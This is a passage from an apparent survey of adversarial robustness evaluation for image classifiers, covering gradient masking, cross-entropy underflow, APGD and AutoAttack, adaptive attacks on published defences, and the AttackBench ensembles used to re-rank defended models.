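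Athalye and colleagues used the real encoding to compute the network's output but replaced it with a smooth ramp to compute the gradient, a substitution they call Backward Pass Differentiable Approximation (BPDA). Attacking with BPDA reduced robust accuracy to 30%, well below the roughly 50% that adversarial training achieved without the encoding. The encoding had made adversarial training worse because the network had trained against an attack too weak to expose its errors. The developers' own results had hinted at this weakness, since perturbations made on a different network lowered accuracy to 67%, while the direct attack, which had full access to the defended network, lowered it only to 80%.

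Another defence resized and padded each image at random before classifying it. Its developers attacked it using a small, fixed set of resizing patterns, and the network still correctly classified 32.8% of the images it had classified correctly before the attack. They considered an attack over many more patterns computationally impossible. Athalye and colleagues drew new random patterns at every step of their attack and averaged the gradients. This method, known as Expectation over Transformation, reduced accuracy to 0%.

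PixelDefend is a purification defence. Before classification, it searches near the image for a version to which a generative model assigns a higher probability. Its developers reported 46% accuracy on CIFAR-10, but they did not attack through the purifier because doing so took too much computation and the gradients vanished. Athalye and colleagues applied BPDA here too, computing the gradient as if the purifier returned its input unchanged, and accuracy fell to 9%.

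From these cases they drew up five signs of a masked gradient:

- A one-step attack does better than an attack with many steps.
- An attack without access to the gradient does better than one with access.
- An attack with an unlimited budget fails on some images.
- Random sampling finds damaging changes that the gradient attack misses.
- A larger budget does not make the attack more successful.

In each case, an attack does no better with an advantage than without one, so it must be searching badly. Athalye and colleagues caution that these signs may not detect every masked gradient.

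### How cross-entropy can stall

A gradient can also disappear through rounding, even if the network contains nothing unusual. Write z for the class scores and p for the probabilities, where pᵢ is exp(zᵢ) divided by the sum of the exponentials of all the scores. The gradient of cross-entropy with respect to the image is

> ∇CE = −(1 − p_y) ∇z_y + Σ pᵢ ∇zᵢ, summing over the wrong classes i

When the network is almost certain of the true class y, 1 − p_y and every pᵢ are close to zero.

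Suppose the scores are 12 for the true class and 0 and −4 for two wrong classes. The probability of the first wrong class is then about e⁻¹², or 6 × 10⁻⁶, which 32-bit arithmetic can easily represent. PGD under ℓ∞ uses only the sign of each gradient entry, so a tiny gradient works as well as a large one.

Multiplying the last layer's weights and offsets by ten multiplies all scores by ten. The order of the classes stays the same for every image, so no prediction changes and every perturbation that caused a misclassification still does. But the gap of 12 becomes 120, and e⁻¹²⁰ is about 8 × 10⁻⁵³. The smallest positive number in the 32-bit format is about 1.4 × 10⁻⁴⁵, so the computer stores zero. The true class then gets a probability of exactly 1, both parts of the gradient become zero, and PGD never leaves its starting point, so a tester would count the image as robust.

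Rounding causes errors well before this. At a gap of 20, the true-class probability is within about 2 × 10⁻⁹ of 1, and 32-bit arithmetic rounds it to 1. A program that follows the formula as written then computes the first term as zero but keeps the second, so the attack optimises only for a higher wrong-class score and not for a lower true-class score.

Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, tested PGD on a CIFAR-10 network that Atzmon and colleagues had published. With the network's original scores, nearly every gradient entry was exactly zero and PGD was ineffective. Dividing the scores by a constant was enough to make PGD much more effective.

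A tester cannot know in advance which constant to use, so Croce and Hein designed a loss that does not depend on the scale of the scores. This is the difference-of-logits-ratio loss ("logits" is another word for the class scores):

> DLR = −(z_y − highest wrong-class score) / (highest score − third-highest score)

Multiplying every score by a positive constant scales the numerator and denominator equally, so the ratio doesn't change. In the example, it is −12/16 = −0.75 before the rescaling and −120/160 = −0.75 after it. Since the loss is unchanged for every image, its gradient is unchanged too. Like margin loss, this loss is positive only when the network misclassifies the image.

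Margin loss is the numerator of the ratio loss. It contains no exponentials, so it would not stall in this example, though an extreme rescaling could still make it fail. On individual networks in Croce and Hein's comparison, margin loss was up to 21 points worse than the ratio loss and at most 5 points better.

### APGD and the four attacks in AutoAttack

Croce and Hein also blamed PGD's fixed step size for inflated robustness scores. A step size that works well for one network may work poorly for another, and running more iterations at a poor step size helps little.

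APGD, their version of PGD, starts with a step of 2ε, which spans the whole permitted range of a pixel. In a run of 100 iterations, it reviews the step size after iterations 22, 41, 57, 70, 80, 87, 93 and 99. It halves the step if either of these conditions holds:

1. Fewer than 75% of the steps since the last review increased the loss.
2. The step size stayed the same at the last review, and the best loss found has not improved since then.

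For example, APGD passes the first condition only if at least 15 of the 19 steps between the first two reviews increase the loss. Whenever it halves the step size, it returns to the best point found so far. The large early steps explore the permitted region, and the smaller later ones refine the best result. Each update also includes a quarter of the previous move, which keeps the search from changing direction too abruptly. The user chooses only the number of iterations, and a longer run gets a longer exploration phase.

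Croce and Hein compared APGD with PGD on 43 defended networks under ℓ∞. The table gives the average robust accuracy and uses the version of PGD that most often did best.

| Loss | PGD | APGD |
|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy | 54.84% | 54.00% |
| Margin | 50.42% | 49.46% |
| Ratio (DLR) | 50.47% | 48.53% |

Replacing cross-entropy lowered average robust accuracy by about 4 to 5.5 points, while replacing PGD with APGD lowered it by 1 to 2. Much of the difference between losses came from networks with masked gradients. The choice of loss made little difference on networks trained for ℓ2 robustness.

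AutoAttack combines two forms of APGD with two other attacks, and counts an image as robust only if it survives all four:

- APGD with cross-entropy. This loss pushes the true class's probability as low as possible, which helps against randomised defences, where a perturbation must keep working when the randomness changes.
- APGD with a targeted version of the ratio loss, which aims in turn at each of the nine highest-scoring wrong classes. Rescaling does not affect it, and outside MNIST the targeted version did better than the untargeted one on 35 of 36 networks.
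- FAB, the minimum-norm attack from the previous section, aimed at the same nine classes. It uses the gradients of the class scores instead of the gradient of a loss, and had worked against some networks with masked gradients.
- Square Attack, the random search from the previous section, for networks whose gradients are useless.

Croce and Hein ran AutoAttack on 49 networks without random components and measured a lower robust accuracy than the published figure for 48 of them. The drop exceeded 10 percentage points for 13 networks and 30 points for 8. For the other network, AutoAttack's figure was 0.03 points above the published one, which came from an attack that used 180 restarts and far more computation.

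The next table shows five CIFAR-10 networks under ℓ∞ perturbations, with budgets of 8/255 or 0.031, which are almost the same. Interpolation training and bilateral training are variants of adversarial training. The level-set network is by Atzmon and colleagues.

| Network | Published | APGD, cross-entropy | APGD, targeted ratio | FAB | Square | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Interpolation training | 68.7% | 71.40% | 37.54% | 38.99% | 66.88% | 36.45% |
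| Bilateral training | 66.9% | 69.62% | 29.73% | 29.10% | 66.77% | 26.93% |
| Adversarial training with extra unlabelled images | 62.5% | 61.74% | 59.54% | 60.12% | 66.63% | 59.53% |
| Mądry and colleagues | 47.04% | 44.75% | 44.28% | 44.75% | 53.10% | 44.04% |
| Level-set network | 43.17% | 79.67% | 41.16% | 40.73% | 47.99% | 40.22% |

For the first two networks, APGD with cross-entropy would have confirmed the published claims, but the ratio loss refuted them. For interpolation training, an untargeted ratio loss with five restarts already reduced robust accuracy to 49.40%, and targeting specific classes reduced it to 37.54%.

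Adding only a gradient-free check would not have helped much, because Square Attack gave figures close to the published ones. It did beat cross-entropy APGD on both networks, which is the second of Athalye and colleagues' warning signs, but the difference was three to five points and a tester could easily have overlooked it.

AutoAttack also changed the ranking. In the published figures, interpolation and bilateral training were the two most robust methods in the table, around 20 points better than the adversarial training of Mądry and colleagues, but under AutoAttack they were the two least robust.

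The level-set network's robust accuracy differs between losses almost as much as that of bilateral training, but re-evaluation lowered its published figure by only three points. That figure was 43.17%, far below the 79.67% that a cross-entropy attack gives, so it must have come from a better attack. A published score can therefore be roughly correct even when a cross-entropy attack greatly overestimates the network's robustness.

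### Attacks designed for one defence

By 2020, most developers of defences knew about gradient masking and tested their work with an adaptive attack, meaning one designed with knowledge of the defence. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) circumvented all 13 defences they examined, which came from three leading conferences and had nearly all undergone such a test. They chose each defence to illustrate a particular idea, so the result does not give a failure rate for defences in general, but it shows that withstanding the developers' own adaptive attack did not guarantee robustness.

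One defence failed when only the solver's settings changed. It trained several networks together and rewarded them for disagreeing about the wrong classes. Its developers reported 48.4% accuracy on CIFAR-10 under PGD with an ℓ∞ budget of ε = 0.01, using ten iterations and a step size of ε/10. Ten such steps are only just enough to move a pixel from its original value to the edge of the permitted range. When Tramèr and colleagues tripled the step size, accuracy fell to 26%. It fell to 20% with 50 iterations, 10% with 250, and 7% when they ran the attack three times on each image.

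The next attack started from a badly distorted, misclassified image and moved along the decision boundary towards the original. Repeating it a few times reduced accuracy to 0%. The developers had tested the defence against several attacks, but three of these were nearly identical to PGD and failed for the same reason.

Another defence used error-correcting codes. It gave each class a string of binary digits, trained a separate network to predict each digit, and chose the class whose string best matched the predictions. Its developers reported 57% accuracy on CIFAR-10 at a budget of 0.031 and almost 40% at a budget of 0.5. The second figure should have alarmed them. Pixel values run from 0 to 1, so a budget of 0.5 allows an attacker to turn every image into the same grey square. No classifier can then exceed 10% accuracy on CIFAR-10's ten equally common classes.

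The cause was again numerical instability in the gradients, which arose because the code applied a sigmoid, a logarithm, a softmax and another logarithm in sequence. Tramèr and colleagues removed the first two operations and used margin loss, which reduced accuracy to below 20%. Targeting each wrong class from five starting points reduced accuracy further, to below 5%.

The k-winners-take-all defence deliberately disrupts the network's gradients by keeping only the k largest values in each layer and setting the others to zero. Small changes to the image alter which values are kept, so the class scores jump and the gradient describes only a tiny region around the current point. The developers reported 50.0% accuracy under attack for an adversarially trained version at a budget of 8/255. They had tested the defence with perturbations transferred from another network, but not with attacks that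 search for damaging changes by querying the defended network itself.

When Tramèr and colleagues ran PGD for 400 steps, the loss fluctuated wildly and the attack seemed to find damaging changes only by chance. They then replaced each gradient with an average over 20,000 random points near the current image. After 100 steps with these averages, accuracy was 0.16%. As with thermometer encoding, adversarial training with the defence produced a less robust network than adversarial training alone.

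A longer run, a numerically stable loss and an averaged gradient each solved one of these problems, but none would have solved all three. Tramèr and colleagues conclude that adaptive attacks cannot be automated.

### Newer losses

Work on cross-entropy has continued, with some researchers addressing its rounding errors and others its objective. Yu, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Theoretical Analysis of Relative Errors in Gradient Computations for Adversarial Attacks*, keep cross-entropy but rescale the scores before applying it:

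> loss = CE( t · z / Δ, y )

The program treats Δ, the gap between the two highest scores, as a constant when it computes the gradient. An earlier version of the loss used t = 1, which rescales any gap, whether 12 or 120, to 1, so the wrong class always has a usable probability.

Yu and colleagues choose t to minimise the worst-case rounding error relative to the size of the gradient. For an attack that has not yet succeeded, this means maximising t(1 − p), where p is the top class's probability after rescaling. With two classes, this expression equals t/(1 + eᵗ), which peaks at about t = 1.28, only 4% above its value at t = 1. The best t can be larger with more classes. Yu and colleagues report that the new loss outperforms cross-entropy, margin loss and the ratio loss on MNIST, CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100.

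More accurate gradients help only if the exact gradient is informative. One of the 13 defences that Tramèr and colleagues evaluated trained a network to group each class around a fixed centre. The network's highest class score was typically near 0 and the rest near −200, a gap large enough for the wrong-class probabilities to underflow to zero. Dividing the scores by a large constant to prevent this reduced accuracy only from 24% to 18%. Accuracy fell below 0.5% only when they replaced the loss with one that moved the image's internal representation directly towards the centre of a wrong class.

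Cross-entropy can also select the wrong perturbation when there is no rounding error, as in the earlier three-class example. *SDM* (Liu, Hu and colleagues, 2026) gives a real ten-class case in which one perturbation of an image failed with a cross-entropy of 1.196, while another succeeded with 1.057. Tramèr and colleagues call a loss consistent if a higher value always means a stronger attack, so cross-entropy is not consistent.

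SDM, short for Sequential Difference Maximization, divides the search for an adversarial example into stages. The first stage lowers the probability of the true class. The later stages raise the probability of the most likely wrong class relative to the true one, while lowering that of another competing class. Each stage starts where the last one ended, and the cycle can repeat. Liu and colleagues report that SDM is stronger than earlier attacks for the computation it uses.

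SDM does not solve the rounding problem. Its first-stage gradient is the cross-entropy gradient multiplied by p_y. When p_y rounds to 1 and the other probabilities round to 0, both gradients are zero, and so is the gradient of the probability difference used in the later stages. In the example with a gap of 120, SDM would stall as PGD does.

### Telling a failed attack from a robust network

A tester might hope to spot a failing attack by watching its progress. In *Geometry Is Not Robustness*, Durgule (2026) recorded every step of 20-step PGD attacks on three small networks that classify pictures of clothing. One was trained normally and two adversarially, with ℓ∞ budgets of 0.1 and 0.2. For 3,000 correctly classified images per network, Durgule tracked the loss, the agreement between successive gradients, and the step at which the prediction first became wrong.

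The two adversarially trained networks had substantially different robust accuracy, but their average loss curves and gradient agreement were similar. The step at which the attack first succeeded distinguished them better. A smoothly rising loss is therefore weak evidence of how robust a network is. The study could not test whether an erratic loss reveals gradient masking, because none of its networks had a defence that interfered with gradients. The loss fluctuated wildly in the attack on k-winners-take-all, which suggests that an erratic loss sometimes does reveal masking.

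One example is the defence in *Reinforcement Learning Disrupts Gradient-Based Adversarial Optimization* (Zou, Singelée and colleagues, June 2026), which trains image classifiers by trial and error. The network picks a label at random according to its own probabilities, receives a reward of 1 if the label is right and 0 if it is wrong, and becomes more likely to repeat rewarded choices. The basic method uses no adversarial examples. For a six-layer network on CIFAR-10, it raised accuracy under PGD from 5% to 56% and lowered accuracy on unaltered images by only two to three percentage points.

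Zou and colleagues also made perturbations on a conventionally trained network with the same architecture and applied them to the new one, which significantly reduced its accuracy. An attack with no access to the new network's gradients had therefore succeeded where PGD struggled, which is one of the warning signs from 2018. The tests on this network point to a failing attack rather than a robust model, so the 56% is not a believable robust accuracy.

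Zou and colleagues acknowledge that the damaging changes still exist, but they count the disrupted gradients as a useful layer of defence because the gradients are smaller and change direction unpredictably. The first reason is weak, because the usual ℓ∞ version of PGD uses only the signs of the gradient, not its size. Unless the gradients are small enough to underflow, most of the protection must come from their unpredictable directions, and averaging over nearby points is a known way to deal with those.

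The evidence is less clear for Zou and colleagues' second method, which combines reinforcement learning with adversarial training. Under APGD with cross-entropy, its robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 was 36.27%, compared with 24.87% for conventional adversarial training. They report that it also did best under AutoAttack, transferred perturbations and Square Attack, so the advantage does not depend on gradient attacks alone. But the 11-point gap was measured with cross-entropy, the loss that most often stalls. Thermometer encoding and k-winners-take-all also seemed to improve adversarial training until researchers designed attacks for them. An attack that averages gradients over nearby points, or starts from a transferred perturbation, would better test whether the gain is real.

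### Whether a standard ensemble is enough

One could argue that AutoAttack has solved this problem, because its component attacks fail in different ways and it needs no tuning, so one bad loss or step size can no longer mislead a developer who runs it.

The reply is largely right for ordinary adversarially trained networks. On the network of Mądry and colleagues, AutoAttack's three gradient-based attacks gave robust accuracies within half a percentage point of one another, and combining all four of its attacks gave an accuracy only 0.24 points lower than the strongest of the three.

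AutoAttack also broke some defences that Tramèr and colleagues attacked by hand. The table compares three defences that appear in both papers. Each cell gives robust accuracy before and after the stronger attack. The networks and budgets sometimes differ between the two columns, so only the sizes of the drops can be compared.

| Defence | AutoAttack | Attack designed for the defence |
|---|---|---|
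| Class centres | 31.4% → 0.00% | 24% → below 0.5% |
| Networks trained to disagree | 30.4% → 0.00% | 48.4% → 0% |
| k-winners-take-all | 52.4% → 18.50% | 50.0% → 0.16% |

AutoAttack broke the first two defences without adjustment, so the claim that adaptive attacks cannot be automated is too strong for defences like these. The third defence has discontinuous scores, and standard AutoAttack greatly overestimated its robust accuracy. FAB found no adversarial perturbations, and nearly all of AutoAttack's success came from Square Attack. When Croce and Hein gave Square Attack twice as many queries and ten restarts, robust accuracy on 500 images fell to 8.0%.

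Randomised defences also need a modified attack. Croce and Hein averaged 20 gradients at every step and used untargeted losses. They left out FAB because its adversarial examples lie so close to the decision boundary that slight random variation can undo the misclassification. The modified attack gave a robust accuracy below the published figure in all nine tests, and by more than 10 points in seven.

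One of these defences, ME-Net, also purifies its input by deleting random pixels and reconstructing the image. The two APGD attacks reduced the robust accuracy of its adversarially trained version from a published 52.8% to 26.3%. No other attacks contributed to that result, so it lacked the usual protection of a varied ensemble. For other purifying defences, such as PixelDefend, the tester must first find a usable substitute for the purifier's gradient, which a fixed set of attacks does not supply.

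Croce and Hein recommend AutoAttack as the minimum test for a new defence, but do not claim that it is the strongest possible attack. According to *Reliable Robustness Evaluation via Automatically Constructed Attack Ensembles* (2022), which searches for better combinations of attacks, the RobustBench leaderboard lists both the accuracy under AutoAttack and the best known accuracy for each of its more than 120 defences.

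## Thirty models re-ranked across four distances and many budgets

Researchers have published dozens of gradient attacks, usually with a comparison in which the new attack wins. These comparisons are hard to combine because the models, settings and amounts of computation differ from paper to paper. *AttackBench* (Cinà, Rony and colleagues, 2024) reran 20 attacks under equal conditions. Software libraries often contain their own versions of an attack, so it tested 102 implementations from six public libraries and the developers' original code. Scionis and colleagues, four of whom had worked on AttackBench, then used its scoring method to combine attacks and rank 30 defended models.

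### One query limit for every attack

Cinà and colleagues allowed each attack 2,000 queries per image. A query is either a forward pass, which computes the class scores, or a backward pass, which computes a gradient. They counted queries rather than steps because some attacks make several passes through the network at each step, which would make a comparison by steps unfair.

They did not change the attack code, but wrapped the model in a program that counted the queries. Once an attack reached the limit, the program returned a correct prediction and a zero gradient, so the attack could keep running but make no further progress. The program also saved the smallest successful perturbation from the whole run. Some attack implementations return only the last one they tried, even if an earlier one was smaller.

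Fixed-budget attacks don't look for the smallest perturbation, so Cinà and colleagues ran each one ten times at different budgets. They doubled the budget after a failure and halved it after a success until they had one of each, then used the remaining runs to narrow the gap between the two budgets. The ten runs shared the 2,000 queries, whereas a minimum-norm attack could use all of them on a single search.

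The limit therefore suits minimum-norm attacks somewhat better. It allows 1,000 steps for an attack that makes one forward and one backward pass per step. Cinà and colleagues cite four earlier papers that used this setting, three of which introduced attacks by members of their own team.

### Scoring an attack against the best known result

Each attack yields an estimated radius for every image, and so a robustness curve. For comparison, Cinà and colleagues construct an ideal attack by taking, for each image, the smallest perturbation that any implementation found. An attack's optimality score is

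> optimality = (ρ₀ · ε₀ − A) / (ρ₀ · ε₀ − A*)

Here ρ₀ is the model's accuracy on unaltered images, and ε₀ is the smallest budget at which the ideal attack breaks every image. A and A* are the areas under the attack's curve and the ideal attack's curve between 0 and ε₀. The score is 1 if the attack matches the ideal on every image, and 0 if it breaks no correctly classified image within ε₀.

Suppose there are four images, all classified correctly, and two attacks, P and Q. The table gives the size of the smallest perturbation that each attack finds.

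| | Image 1 | Image 2 | Image 3 | Image 4 | Area under the curve |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| P | 1 | 2 | 3 | 6 | 2.5 |
| Q | 2 | 3 | 2 | 4 | 2.75 |
| Ideal | 1 | 2 | 2 | 4 | 2.25 |

The ideal attack has broken every image at a budget of 4, so ε₀ is 4. The area under a curve is the average size of the perturbations, with any size above ε₀ counted as ε₀. For P, this is (1 + 2 + 3 + 4)/4 = 2.5. P scores (4 − 2.5)/(4 − 2.25) = 0.86, and Q scores (4 − 2.75)/(4 − 2.25) = 0.71.

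One very robust image can shrink the differences between scores. If Q needed a perturbation of 40 to break image 4 and P needed 60, ε₀ would be 40, and P would score 0.99 and Q 0.98, even though their results on the other three images would be unchanged. Two attacks with scores near 100% and only one percentage point apart can therefore still differ considerably on most images.

### Leading attacks and faulty implementations

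Cinà and colleagues averaged the scores over five CIFAR-10 models and four models for ImageNet, a set of larger photographs in 1,000 classes. On CIFAR-10, σ-zero led under ℓ0 with 98.4%, followed by FMN (Fast Minimum-Norm) with 85.3%. PDPGD, a primal-dual method, led under ℓ1 with 93.2%. Under ℓ2, DDN, which adjusts the direction and size of the perturbation separately, tied with APGD at 92.9%. Targeted APGD led under ℓ∞ with 97.6%. The ImageNet leaders were the same except under ℓ1, where APGD narrowly beat PDPGD.

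Members of the AttackBench team had helped develop σ-zero and DDN. APGD was developed by other researchers and had to divide its queries among ten runs, so its high scores are more impressive than those of σ-zero and DDN.

Nearly all the leading attacks normalise or project the gradient, so step length does not depend on the gradient's size. None of the attacks that ranked first used a fixed step size, which fits Croce and Hein's criticism of PGD. No attack scored 100%, so for every attack there were images on which another attack found a smaller perturbation.

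Different implementations of the same attack sometimes gave very different results. Under ℓ1 on CIFAR-10, the developers' version of APGD scored 90.9%, while the version in the ART library scored about 26%. By default, ART starts the attack from five random points instead of one, and these restarts used up the queries before the search reached smaller budgets. Extra restarts would not lower the score in this way with a single budget and no query limit.

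On ImageNet, the developers' version of APGD was weaker than the one in another library, AdvLib, scoring 36.2% against 95.9% under ℓ2 and 39.1% against 97% under ℓ∞. Cinà and colleagues point out that the developers' version uses cross-entropy by default, while AdvLib's uses the ratio loss. The choice of loss may not fully explain the gap, because the two versions gave similar results on CIFAR-10.

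They also found programming errors, including one that could crash the Foolbox library's FMN implementation under ℓ0 during the projection step. In a short follow-up, *Evaluating the Evaluators*, Cinà, Pintor and colleagues (2025) conclude that testers should check an implementation before relying on it. They note that the European Union's AI Act requires high-risk systems to be robust, so a faulty attack could lead someone to certify a fragile model.

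### Combining attacks under a query limit

Since no attack was best on every image, Scionis and colleagues looked for combinations that would come close to the ideal attack with a fixed amount of computation. They used 20 defended CIFAR-10 models (C1 to C20) and 10 ImageNet models (I1 to I10). They chose the combinations using 17 models and kept the other 13 for testing.

Their pool held seven minimum-norm solvers, though not every solver handles every distance. Each solver could run in its ordinary form, with each of the nine highest-scoring wrong classes as a target, and, for most solvers, from five random starting points. The algorithm divides a total of 4,000, 8,000 or 12,000 queries per image among these runs:

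1. Start with no queries for any run.
2. For each run, consider raising its allocation to every higher multiple of 100, up to 1,000.
3. For each of these options, calculate how much the average optimality score over the 17 models would rise, and divide the rise by the number of added queries.
4. Make the change with the largest rise per query. Repeat until the queries run out or no change helps.

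Suppose raising one run from 400 to 1,000 queries would add 2 points to the average score, while giving 100 queries to an unused run would add 1 point. The algorithm chooses the second option because it adds 0.01 points per query, compared with 0.0033 for the first. The algorithm is greedy, meaning it always takes the best next step, so it may miss the best overall combination. Because it never takes queries away from a run, the 8,000-query combination contains the 4,000-query one, and the 12,000-query combination contains both.

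An attack that is strong by itself can add nothing to a combination. DDN shared first place under ℓ2 in AttackBench, yet it received no queries in any of the ℓ2 combinations. An extra attack helps only on images where it finds a smaller perturbation than the others do.

Scionis and colleagues added one solver of their own, a minimum-norm version of APGD. It estimates the distance to the decision boundary from the gradient and uses that estimate as its first budget. It then shrinks the budget towards the smallest successful perturbation after each success and expands it after each failure. One run therefore replaces the repeated runs at different budgets that AttackBench needed.

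Members of the team also helped to develop FMN and σ-zero, so three of the seven solvers are partly or wholly theirs. These three account for 8,800 of the 12,000 queries under ℓ0, 9,300 under ℓ1 and 8,500 under ℓ∞, but only 2,900 under ℓ2. A successful perturbation is valid whoever developed the solver, so this overlap matters more for the optimality scores, which are measured against an ideal attack drawn from the same pool of solvers.

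The average optimality scores on the 17 models used for selection and the 13 held-out models differed by less than 0.4 points. Scionis and colleagues take this as evidence that the combinations work on unseen defences. But seven of the 13 come from the same papers as models in the selection set, so the result is weaker evidence that the combinations would work on a new kind of defence.

### Scores at AutoAttack's own budgets

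The fairest comparison with AutoAttack uses the standard budget for each distance. For ℓ1, ℓ2 and ℓ∞, the standard budgets are 12, 0.5 and 8/255 on CIFAR-10, and 40, 3 and 4/255 on ImageNet. AutoAttack has no ℓ0 version. The table compares AutoAttack with the 12,000-query combinations on the 13 held-out models, using 1,000 images per model. A lower robust accuracy means a stronger attack.

| Distance | Models on which the combination was at least as strong | Mean change in robust accuracy | Largest fall | Largest rise |
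|---|---|---|---|---|
| ℓ1 | 10 of 13 | −0.6 points | I3: 34.5% → 32.0% | C12: 14.7% → 15.0% |
| ℓ2 | 13 of 13 | −1.5 points | I3: 20.3% → 15.5% | none |
| ℓ∞ | 5 of 13 | +0.2 points | C10: 57.6% → 57.4% | I6: 32.2% → 33.1% |

The ℓ2 average hides a large difference between models. Three ImageNet models, I3, I9 and I10, lost between 3.9 and 4.8 points each, while the other ten lost 0.7 points on average. On I3, 203 of the 1,000 images survived AutoAttack but only 155 survived the combination, so AutoAttack overstated this model's robustness by almost a third.

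Extra computation is only part of the reason. AutoAttack skips an image as soon as one of its attacks succeeds, so it uses more queries on more robust models. Under ℓ2, it used between 5,872 and 7,006 queries per image on seven of the eight held-out CIFAR-10 models, but the 4,000-query combination was at least as strong on all seven.

Under ℓ∞, by contrast, AutoAttack kept a small advantage even against combinations given 12,000 queries. Scionis and colleagues suggest that ℓ∞ attacks are already close to their limit because researchers have studied this distance the most. They also point out that a test at one budget disadvantages the combinations, which they optimised for the whole curve.

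The combinations look better when measured by optimality over the whole curve, matching or beating AutoAttack on all 13 models under ℓ1, 12 under ℓ2 and 10 under ℓ∞. But AutoAttack gives only one point on the curve per run, so Scionis and colleagues ran it at ten budgets for each model and joined the points with straight lines. If robust accuracy drops from 60% at one budget to 20% at the next, falling steeply at first and then levelling off, the true value halfway between them might be 35%, but a straight line gives 40%. This makes AutoAttack look weaker than it is. Where the curve bends the other way, the line can make AutoAttack look stronger than it is.

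The optimality gaps under ℓ∞ are small enough for this to matter. For example, C3 scored 99.62% with AutoAttack and 99.75% with the combination. The direct comparison, which needs no interpolation, favours AutoAttack under ℓ∞, so the combination's lead there is doubtful. Under ℓ2, the direct comparison and the curves agree.

All the solvers in the pool use gradients, so the combinations are a poor choice against defences that mask gradients. AutoAttack's success against k-winners-take-all came almost entirely from Square Attack, which does not use gradients, and the pool contains no equivalent. Scionis and colleagues acknowledge this and suggest adding gradient-free attacks, which only have to supply a perturbation size for each image.

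### Ranking a defence by its whole curve

To rank the models without choosing a budget, Scionis and colleagues apply the idea of an ideal to the defences. For each image, they take the largest radius that any model in the pool achieved. These radii define a curve for an ideal defence, and each model gets a score called the Defense Optimality Index, or DOI:

> DOI = area under the model's curve / area under the ideal defence's curve

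Both areas extend to the budget at which the ideal defence fails on every image. Every model's robust accuracy is zero beyond that point, so the area under a model's curve equals its mean estimated radius, with a radius of zero for images it misclassifies without any attack. Ranking models by DOI is therefore the same as ranking them by mean radius. Adding a model to the pool can change the existing models' scores but not their order.

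A mean gives weight to very large radii. Suppose model U has radii of 1, 1, 1 and 1 on four test images, and model V has radii of 0.5, 0.5, 0.5 and 6. The ideal defence has radii of 1, 1, 1 and 6, with a mean of 2.25. Dividing each model's mean by the ideal mean gives U a score of 1/2.25 = 0.44 and V a score of 1.875/2.25 = 0.83. V ranks well ahead, although U is right on all four images at a budget of 0.75 and V on only one.

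DOI counts all budgets equally, up to the largest radius in the pool, so users don't have to choose a budget. Scionis and colleagues advise users comparing two models to look at both the total area and the part of the curve that matters for their purpose.

### How far the rankings moved

Changing only the attack hardly affected the order. Under ℓ2 on ImageNet at the standard budget, replacing AutoAttack with the 12,000-query combination made I9 and I10 swap places, but they now differ by only one image in a thousand. I3 lost almost five points but stayed fifth. On CIFAR-10, C5 rose from sixth to fourth, though only 0.3 points separate the models now in fourth and sixth place.

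Such gaps are too small to rank the models reliably with 1,000 images. If two models disagree on 100 images, the standard error of the difference between their accuracies is about one percentage point, so a gap of 0.3 points could easily reverse with another sample of images.

Changing the budget shifted the models' ranks much more. Scionis and colleagues ranked the models under AutoAttack at ten budgets. Under ℓ2, the best and worst ranks of 17 of the 20 CIFAR-10 models differed by at least five places, and under ℓ∞ those of all ten ImageNet models differed by at least two.

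These counts probably overstate the instability, because two models can swap places over a tiny difference. At very small budgets, the ranking is close to a ranking by ordinary accuracy, and at very large ones almost every model's accuracy is near zero. The scores from the 12,000-query combinations can also be used to check whether the ranking at the standard budget resembles the ranking by the whole curve, with the attack and the images held fixed.

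On CIFAR-10, no model moves more than two places between the two rankings under ℓ1 or ℓ∞, but first place changes under ℓ∞. At 8/255, C4 and C19 lead with 67.9% and 67.8%, and C6 is third with 66.7%. By DOI, C6 is first with 87.7%, and C4 and C19 have about 84%.

The differences are larger under ℓ2, where accuracy at a single budget is a misleading guide to the full curves of C8 and C9. C8 ranks 14th at the standard budget of 0.5, with 62.2% robust accuracy, but third by DOI. C9 rises from 15th at that budget to seventh by DOI, while C19 falls from fifth to eighth. C19 is more than 11 points ahead of C9 at 0.5, but their curves cross at a larger budget.

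The largest changes came from changing the distance. The table gives the DOI rank of five CIFAR-10 models, with the score in brackets.

| Model | Distance used in its training | ℓ0 | ℓ1 | ℓ2 | ℓ∞ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| C6 | ℓ∞ | 13th (36.0%) | 14th (25.5%) | 16th (54.2%) | 1st (87.7%) |
| C8 | ℓ1 | 3rd (63.4%) | 1st (81.9%) | 3rd (73.9%) | 16th (43.3%) |
| C9 | ℓ1, ℓ2 and ℓ∞ | 2nd (64.6%) | 3rd (60.0%) | 7th (60.4%) | 15th (45.6%) |
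| C11 | ℓ2 | 5th (50.1%) | 2nd (64.1%) | 1st (82.0%) | 12th (54.5%) |
| C16 | ℓ0 | 1st (72.2%) | 18th (17.3%) | 18th (19.9%) | 18th (13.5%) |

Some of these ranks also exaggerate the differences between models with nearly tied scores. Under ℓ2, the models from 9th to 16th place score between 54.2% and 58.3%, so C6's exact position among them means little. C6 is still about 28 points behind the leader, C11, which scores 82.0%. C16 also falls from first under ℓ0 to third from last under each of the other distances, where it scores 20% or less.

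The ImageNet ranking was steadier, with I4, I9 and I10 in the top four under all four distances. All ten ImageNet models were trained against ℓ∞ attacks, whereas the CIFAR-10 pool mixes models trained for different distances.

Each distance allows a different set of changes, so C6's low ranks under ℓ0, ℓ1 and ℓ2 do not mean that its rank under the fourth distance was wrong. I3's lower score under a stronger attack, however, does correct an error.

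### The case for radii and curves

Liang and colleagues argue that robust accuracy at one budget is a poor measure of robustness. They found no rigorous reason for the usual ℓ∞ budget of about 0.03 and suspect that researchers settled on it by habit. The common justification, that a change of this size should leave the correct label the same, applies equally to many other budgets.

They suggest that the familiar trade-off between ordinary and robust accuracy is an example of the same problem. Ordinary accuracy is robust accuracy at a budget of zero, so a model that scores higher on one measure and lower on the other may perform best at a different budget.

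Liang and colleagues prefer to report each image's radius, which also identifies the images on which a model is most fragile. They add that the radius is more reliable because it stays the same when several perturbations are equally small. That is true of the exact radius, but testers have only estimates, which depend on the solver. On the same 88 CIFAR-10 images under ℓ1, the median radius was 10.50 with FAB and about 30% lower, at 7.29, with PWCF. Reporting radii therefore still requires strong attacks.

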